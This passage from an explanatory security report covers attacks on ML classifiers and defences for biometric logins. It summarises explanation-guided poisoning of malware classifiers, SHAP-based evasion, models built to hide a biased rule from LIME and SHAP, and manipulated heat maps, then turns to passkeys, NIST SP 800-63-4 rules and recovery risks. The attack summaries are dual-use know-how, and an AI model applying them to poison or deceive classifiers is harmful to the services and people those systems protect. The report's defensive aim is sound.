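Against the commercial service Face++, with 50 people enrolled, 8 of 15 attackers (53%) succeeded without LIME and 9 (60%) succeeded with it, using about 160 queries in each case. On a system that recognised computers by the timing of their USB connections, five of seven attackers succeeded without LIME and four with it. LIME helped more in one test on FaceNet, where successes rose from 6 to 12 of 15. The attackers could not choose their victim and counted a match with any of 15 known usernames as a success.

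*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a poisoning attack planned with SHAP, which identified the features with the most influence on the classifier. Security companies often train their classifiers on files that anyone can submit, so an attacker can submit harmless files that contain a trigger pattern and later add the same pattern to malware.

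In the strongest attack on one classifier, the attacker added a pattern of 8 out of 2,351 features to 1% of the training files. The classifier then detected less than 3% of the malware carrying the pattern, although it had previously recognised all of it, and its accuracy on ordinary files barely changed. That attacker could set any feature to any value found in harmless files. When the attacker could only query the model and use 17 features that a tool can safely change in a real program, the classifier still detected about 45% of the malware carrying the pattern.

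SHAP can also help an attacker fool a model without tampering with its training data. *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (2026) uses SHAP values to choose changes to an input that make image models misclassify it or lose confidence. The attack assumes full access to the model, which would let an attacker compute explanations even if the service provided none.

### When the explanation is false

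The company that builds a model can also design it to give misleading explanations. LIME and SHAP test altered copies of a record, many of which don't resemble real data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that detect these copies. The models apply a biased rule to real records and a harmless rule to the artificial ones, so the explanation shows the harmless rule. A dishonest vendor could use this method to hide a risk score that penalises people from one country. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence.

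An outsider can falsify a heat map by changing the input. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, found barely visible changes to a picture that made its heat map match any map they chose, while the model's output stayed almost the same. This is possible because a model's output can be nearly level overall but full of tiny ripples. Take the function:

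f(x) = x + 0.01 × sin(1000x)

Moving x from 0 to about 0.003 raises the output by only 0.003 but changes the slope from 11 to −9, so a heat map based on the slope would reverse. An impostor who got past a face check could use such a small change in the input to draw an analyst's attention away from the edge of a mask. Smoothing out the ripples makes the map harder to manipulate.

Explanations can also mislead when nobody has tampered with them. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, prove that one version of SHAP gives credit to features the model never uses if they carry the same information as a feature it does use. If a feature worth 40 points has three unused features that carry the same information, this version gives each of the four 10 points. An analyst could then investigate three features that had no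 effect on the score.

An analyst should treat the explanation as a hint about where to look, and can rely on facts confirmed elsewhere, such as a log entry showing a new device. An auditor can test the model's decisions directly by changing one detail of a real login to another realistic value, such as a different country, and seeing whether the decision changes. This works even if the model was built to conceal its rule on artificial inputs, because it still applies the rule to realistic ones. The auditor can measure error rates for each group of users without any explanation method. They must also confirm that the company supplied the model it actually uses, for example by rerunning past logins and comparing the scores with those on record.

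### Does secrecy protect?

Withholding some details protects a system much more than withholding others. Withholding the exact score raised the number of attempts needed to recover a template from about 50 to about 2,000. Withholding feature rankings would have made no difference on average in the tests by Magara and colleagues, and Garcia and colleagues needed no explanation from the service. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from examining a system for flaws or bias.

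Designers should consider how an impostor could use a message before the service shows it to an unverified user. "Use the phone you registered" helps only someone who has the phone. "The picture was too dark" helps an impostor somewhat, but the fake must still pass the liveness check and the matcher. "We detected the edge of a screen" reveals exactly which fault an attacker needs to fix and is of little use to an honest user.

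### Who should see what

A service can resolve much of the conflict by giving different people different amounts of detail:

| Person | What they can see | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified user | Whether the login succeeded, simple faults in the picture, another way to log in | A few attempts per account and device |
| Owner who has logged in another way | Which check failed, which data it used, what would have changed the result | Explanations of their own past logins only |
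| Analyst | Scores, thresholds, feature weights and log entries | Assigned cases only, with a record of each viewing |
| Auditor | The model, its training data and its error rates, with freedom to run tests | A secure environment |

The measure in the second row lets a company meet a legal duty to explain without giving an anonymous caller the same information. Allana and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, recommend similar measures: role-based access, monitoring and query limits. *SoK* lists access control as a proposal, not as a defence tested against these attacks.

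Attackers can get around limits on each account by spreading their queries over many accounts, and someone who wants to copy a model can open accounts of their own, so the service must also look for patterns across accounts. A strict lockout lets anyone shut out the owner by failing on purpose. It is safer to turn off only the face check after several failures and ask for a passcode or key, as Face ID does.

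Stored explanations also need protection. *SoK* describes how Luo and colleagues used Shapley values from Google, Microsoft and IBM services to reconstruct the private data people had submitted. An explanation of a refused login could similarly reveal a customer's location or habits, so the service should restrict access to it and delete it once nobody needs it.

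## Which defences work when the model is fooled?

The most reliable defence is to require something that a fake cannot supply, so that fooling the model is not enough to get in. At login, this is usually a cryptographic key on the user's device. Adversarial training, hiding the model's scores and checking the camera's data make the model harder to fool, but none guarantees that it will reject a good fake. A key does not help, however, if an impostor opened the account or if help-desk staff reset it for the wrong person.

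### A passkey login, step by step

A passkey is a pair of linked keys that a device creates for one website. The website stores the public key. The private key stays on the device, or in an online account that copies it to the user's other devices. A login then works like this:

1. The website sends a fresh random number.
2. The browser passes the number to the device along with the website's address, and the device looks for a passkey it created for that address.
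3. The user shows the device their face or finger, or enters a PIN. If the check succeeds, the device unlocks the private key.
4. The device signs the random number and the address with the private key.
5. The website checks the signature with the public key.

The website learns only that somebody passed the check on the device.

A toy version of RSA, one method of signing, shows how the website can check a signature without knowing the private key. Suppose that the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. The device condenses the random number and the address into a short number, here 4. With "mod 33" meaning the remainder after division by 33:

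signature = 4⁷ mod 33 = 16

check = 16³ mod 33 = 4

The check gives 4, so the website accepts the login. If the condensed number at the next login is 5, an attacker who resends the old signature will fail, because the check still gives 4. Anyone could work out a private key this small, but real keys are long enough to prevent that in practice.

The address in step 2 protects users from phishing. A phishing page has a different address, so the device finds no passkey for it and signs nothing. NIST calls a login method phishing-resistant if it protects users without relying on their vigilance. One-time codes that users type in do not qualify, because a phishing page can pass them straight on to the real website.

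| Attack | Result against a passkey login |
|---|---|
| Injected deepfake or cloned voice | Fails, because the website accepts no video or sound |
| Stolen password and copied browser details | Fails, unless the account still accepts the password |
| Master faces tried on many accounts | Needs each victim's device |
| Template stolen from a central database | Fails, because the website stores no templates |
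| Mask shown to a stolen phone | Can work |
| Stolen session cookie | Can work |
| Account opened by an impostor | Not affected, and the passkey protects the impostor |

Copying keys between devices through an online account is convenient, but someone who takes over the account may get the keys too. The highest of NIST's three security levels therefore requires a key that cannot leave its hardware.

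### Ways around the key

People lose phones, so every service needs a way to let them back in, and an attacker can claim to have lost one. If the service then asks for a selfie video, the attacker only needs to fool the face check, and the key gives no protection.

NIST allows three ways to recover an account that normally needs two proofs to log in. The user can enter two recovery codes obtained in different ways, enter one code and use a login method they still have, or repeat the identity check from enrolment. A code sent by text message expires after 10 minutes and one sent by email after 24 hours. The service must notify the user of every recovery, which gives the real owner a chance to object.

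NIST also allows other methods, such as speaking to an employee, if the service has analysed and documented the risk. An impostor with a cloned voice and stolen personal details can then try to deceive the employee, who may not notice that the voice is synthetic.

An intruder who gets in once can also add their own passkey and keep using it after the owner changes the password. *Maybe there's only one passkey?* (Daffalla, Myers and colleagues, 2026) examines how people investigate and deal with this on three popular services, and the challenges they face. When anyone adds a login method, NIST requires the service to notify the user through a channel separate from the one used to add it.

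A stolen session cookie lets a thief skip the login. NIST points to an emerging specification, device bound session credentials, in which the browser keeps proving that it holds a key. This makes a copied cookie useless on another device, though malicious software on the victim's device could still act within the open session.

### What NIST requires of biometrics

NIST's 2025 guidelines, SP 800-63-4, are voluntary for organisations outside government. Federal agencies must implement such guidelines within a year of publication, according to the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services. The guidelines use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and several of the limits on biometrics at login are only recommendations.

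The central requirement in NIST's guidelines is that a service may use a biometric only together with a physical device that proves it holds a secret, such as a phone with a cryptographic key. The service must always offer an alternative without biometrics. Face recognition must include a liveness check, which NIST only recommends for fingerprints and irises. NIST bans voice comparison, so US agencies that follow the guidelines cannot use it, though banks outside government still can.

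Using the biometric must also be a separate step from unlocking the phone. For face recognition, the user must take an explicit action, such as tapping a button, because a front camera can capture the user's face when they don't mean to log in.

A service that compares biometrics centrally must authenticate the sensor or device before capturing the sample. If the comparison happens on the user's device, checking the sensor's integrity is only recommended, even though it is the main protection against injection at login.

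NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, the part of the guidelines that covers new users, is stricter about injection because an applicant has no trusted device yet. Services must check for signs of virtual cameras, simulated phones and altered operating systems, and must examine all submitted pictures and video for forgery. They must also record which fakes they tested their detectors on and how many the detectors missed. Even so, the document describes every type of remote identity proofing as "in some way vulnerable" to such attacks.

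Both parts limit differences between groups of users. At login, the false match rate (FMR) must be no higher than 1 in 10,000 for every demographic group. For new users, no group's error rate may be more than 25% worse than the overall rate, so if a matcher refuses 0.6% of all genuine applicants, it may refuse at most 0.75% of those in any group. These limits can be hard to meet. In the example from Grother's talk, the highest FMR, for men from one region, was more than six times the login limit. However, NIST tells services to consider sex and skin tone, not region of birth.

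### Why the limit on attempts is not enough

NIST allows five failed biometric login attempts in a row, or ten if the system has a liveness check that meets NIST's requirements. After that, the system must wait at least 30 seconds before each new attempt. It must turn off biometric login after 50 failures in total, or 100 with the liveness check.

These limits work well against a stranger who tries their own face. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, even 100 independent attempts give the stranger only about a 1% chance:

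1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

They work much less well against a good fake. NIST recommends that the system accept fewer than 7% of attacks with a fake (its IAPAR). For a fake that succeeds 7% of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is:

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%

With 100 attempts, success is almost certain, and the required delays would add only about 45 minutes. Attempts with the same mask are not independent, so a mask that fails ten times may keep failing. The calculation still shows why NIST does not rely on the biometric alone. The thief must first steal the phone, and NIST requires the service to disable a lost device's login immediately once the owner reports the loss.

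### How FIDO and Kantara check products

The FIDO Alliance certifies biometric components built into devices and remote face checks that compare a selfie with an identity document. Its limits depend on the level of certification.

| Measure | NIST, login | NIST, new users | FIDO, device component | FIDO, remote face check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% or 0.01% | 1% or 0.033% |
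| False non-match rate (FNMR) | 5% (recommended) | 1% | 7% or 5% | 7% or 5% |
| Fakes accepted (IAPAR) | 7% (recommended) | 7% | 15% or 7% for each type | 7% for each type, 4% overall |
| Injection | Sensor check (recommended) | Controls required | Not covered | Laboratory reviews the vendor's documents |

The FIDO rates are not strictly comparable with NIST's, because FIDO measures a complete transaction, which can include several attempts. A FIDO laboratory only confirms that the vendor has documented its protections against injection. It does not test them by attacking the product, so a buyer needs a separate test, such as one under CEN/TS 18099.

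The number of volunteers limits how low an FMR a laboratory can demonstrate. A group of 25 people forms 300 pairs, and 245 people form 29,890. If no pair matched falsely, the 3/n rule used earlier for liveness tests would put the upper bound on the FMR at 1% for the smaller group and 0.01% for the larger one. The true bounds are looser because each person appears in many pairs.

For device components, FIDO's table of limits follows the same pattern, with 1% for levels 1 and 2, tested with 25 volunteers, and 0.01% for levels 1+ and 2+, tested with 245. The accompanying text instead gives 1% for levels 1 and 1+ and 0.01% for levels 2 and 2+. The volunteer numbers fit the table better, but a buyer should ask which limit a certificate refers to. At the levels tested with 25 volunteers, the vendor must also supply its own test data to support an FMR of 1 in 10,000.

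FIDO's test for differences between groups is optional and covers only wrongful refusals, which must be below 6% for each age, gender and skin-tone group. A product could pass this test and still break NIST's rule on false matches in every group.

Kantara does not set its own error limits in this way. Its criteria convert NIST's requirements into "things an assessor can check", as its communications lead says in Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. Kantara published the criteria for new users in March 2026 and those for logins later that year, and they now include detection of injection attacks. Biometric Update's *Kantara publishes Service Assessment Criteria for Identity Assurance Framework* reports that certified services are encouraged, but not required, to move to the new version when they renew. Assessments happen every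 three years, so a service with a valid certificate may not yet have been assessed against the injection requirements.

### The arithmetic of combined checks

Suppose that a service has two checks, each of which accepts 2% of attacks and refuses 5% of genuine users. If users must pass both checks and the errors are independent, the results are:

attacks accepted = 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%

genuine users refused = 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%

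The second check cuts successful attacks by a factor of 50 and nearly doubles the refusals. But a fake that beats one check often has a better chance of beating the other. The general formula is:

attacks accepted = (share that beat the first check) × (share of those that also beat the second)

If 2% of fakes beat the first check and half of those also beat the second, 1% get through. If all of them beat the second, 2% still get through, and the second check only adds refusals of genuine users.

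The opposite happens if users may pass either check:

| Rule | Attacks accepted if errors are independent | Worst case | Genuine users refused if errors are independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Both required | 0.04% | 2% | 9.75% | 10% |
| Either accepted | 3.96% | 4% | 0.25% | 5% |

An alternative login helps users the system refuses but gives attackers another way in. The same trade-off applies within a single biometric. FIDO notes that letting a user enrol two fingers roughly doubles the rate at which strangers get in.

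Attackers can also get in through account recovery. If the login accepts 0.04% of attacks but recovery accepts 5%, an attacker will choose recovery. Improving recovery would then help much more than adding a third check at login, which would make almost no difference.

Designers should choose checks that fail for different reasons. Two liveness checks that examine the same video may share a weakness, especially if they were trained on similar fakes. A face check and a cryptographic key share few weaknesses, since even a perfect deepfake doesn't help an attacker forge the key's signature.

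In identity proofing, two layers can easily miss the same attack. A fraudster with a forged licence that carries their own photo will pass the liveness check because they are a living person, and the face matcher because the photo is theirs. Both checks have worked correctly, so only the document check and any comparison with official records can still stop the fraud. NIST allows the document check to accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents.

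### Mobile driving licences at Login.gov

A digital signature can close much of that gap. In September 2026, Login.gov, the US government's shared login service, began to accept mobile driving licences widely (Will, 2026, *Mobile driver's licenses now widely accepted at Login-dot-gov for ID verification*). A cryptographic check confirms that the licence is valid and unaltered. FedScoop reported that users previously often had to submit a selfie and a photo of their licence for comparison. According to *New ID type*, a notice from Login.gov, the mobile licence replaces the photo of the document and manual entry of the address.

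The signature removes the need to judge from a photo whether a document looks real, a task at which six of seven systems did poorly in the DHS tests. It cannot confirm that the person holding the phone is the licence's owner. If a fraudster got a genuine licence issued in someone else's name, the signature would still be valid.

The change also reaches few people so far. Login.gov accepts mobile licences only from Google Wallet or Samsung Wallet, and using one is optional. As of March 2026, 20 states and one territory offered mobile licences, and 8 million people used them. Login.gov has more than 100 million accounts, according to its *Program Roadmap* (2025), so even if every mobile licence holder had an account, they would make up less than 8% of the total. The government expects the licences to give extra protection against deepfakes and counterfeit documents, but Will's report does not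 give fraud figures from before and after the change.

### What wider use of passkeys shows

Passkeys have spread much further. FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) reports that 5 billion are in active use and that 75% of surveyed consumers had enabled one on at least some accounts. Passwords remain common, and 57% of organisations still rely mainly on phishable methods for employees' daily sign-in (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

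The best data on outcomes are about convenience. In the Passkey Index, which the FIDO Alliance compiled from companies that use passkeys, 93% of passkey sign-ins succeeded, compared with 63% for other methods. Passkey sign-ins took 8.5 seconds on average instead of 31.2, and help-desk incidents about logins fell by 81%. The FIDO Alliance promotes passkeys, and people who set one up may be more comfortable with technology, so passkeys may not explain the whole difference.

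None of these figures measures account takeover. A useful study would compare takeovers on similar accounts with and without passkeys, and count those that happened through account recovery or a password left active. Without such results, the security case rests mainly on how passkeys work. That case is strong for phishing and remote deepfakes, but it is little help in estimating how many criminals switch to targeting the help desk.

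### Should services keep biometrics?

Biometrics are a convenient way to unlock a key, and they can be as secure as a short PIN against a stranger who guesses. NIST allows PINs of four digits and at most ten failed attempts, which gives a 0.1% chance of guessing a random PIN. Ten attempts at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 give the same chance. Real PINs are often easier to guess, and a thief can watch someone enter one, which takes less effort than making a mask to fool face recognition.

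A biometric can also link an account to a person, while a key links it only to a device. This matters most for new users and for the delivery work described earlier. NIST acknowledges that few technical controls can detect or prevent deliberate login sharing. A passkey would not reveal the sharing, because a courier can share the PIN or let someone else enrol a finger. A company with a good reason to know who is working therefore needs its own face check.

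People without a phone are a harder case because NIST forbids biometric logins that don't also involve a physical device. This rules out logging in with only a face check on a shared computer. For enrolment, NIST describes trusted referees, who are trained staff who can help people with no suitable documents, limited access to devices or no home. Biometrics can still be useful in person, where an employee can look for a mask and the applicant needs no device.

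The case against biometrics is strongest when a remote face or voice check is the only barrier. The service then depends on a model whose errors it cannot fully predict, and it may have to store templates centrally, which creates privacy risks. Unlocking a key on the user's phone avoids most of these problems. A bank that already has a remote face check can keep it as an extra signal for unusual payments, but should not let it replace the key or reset a lost one without further proof of identity.
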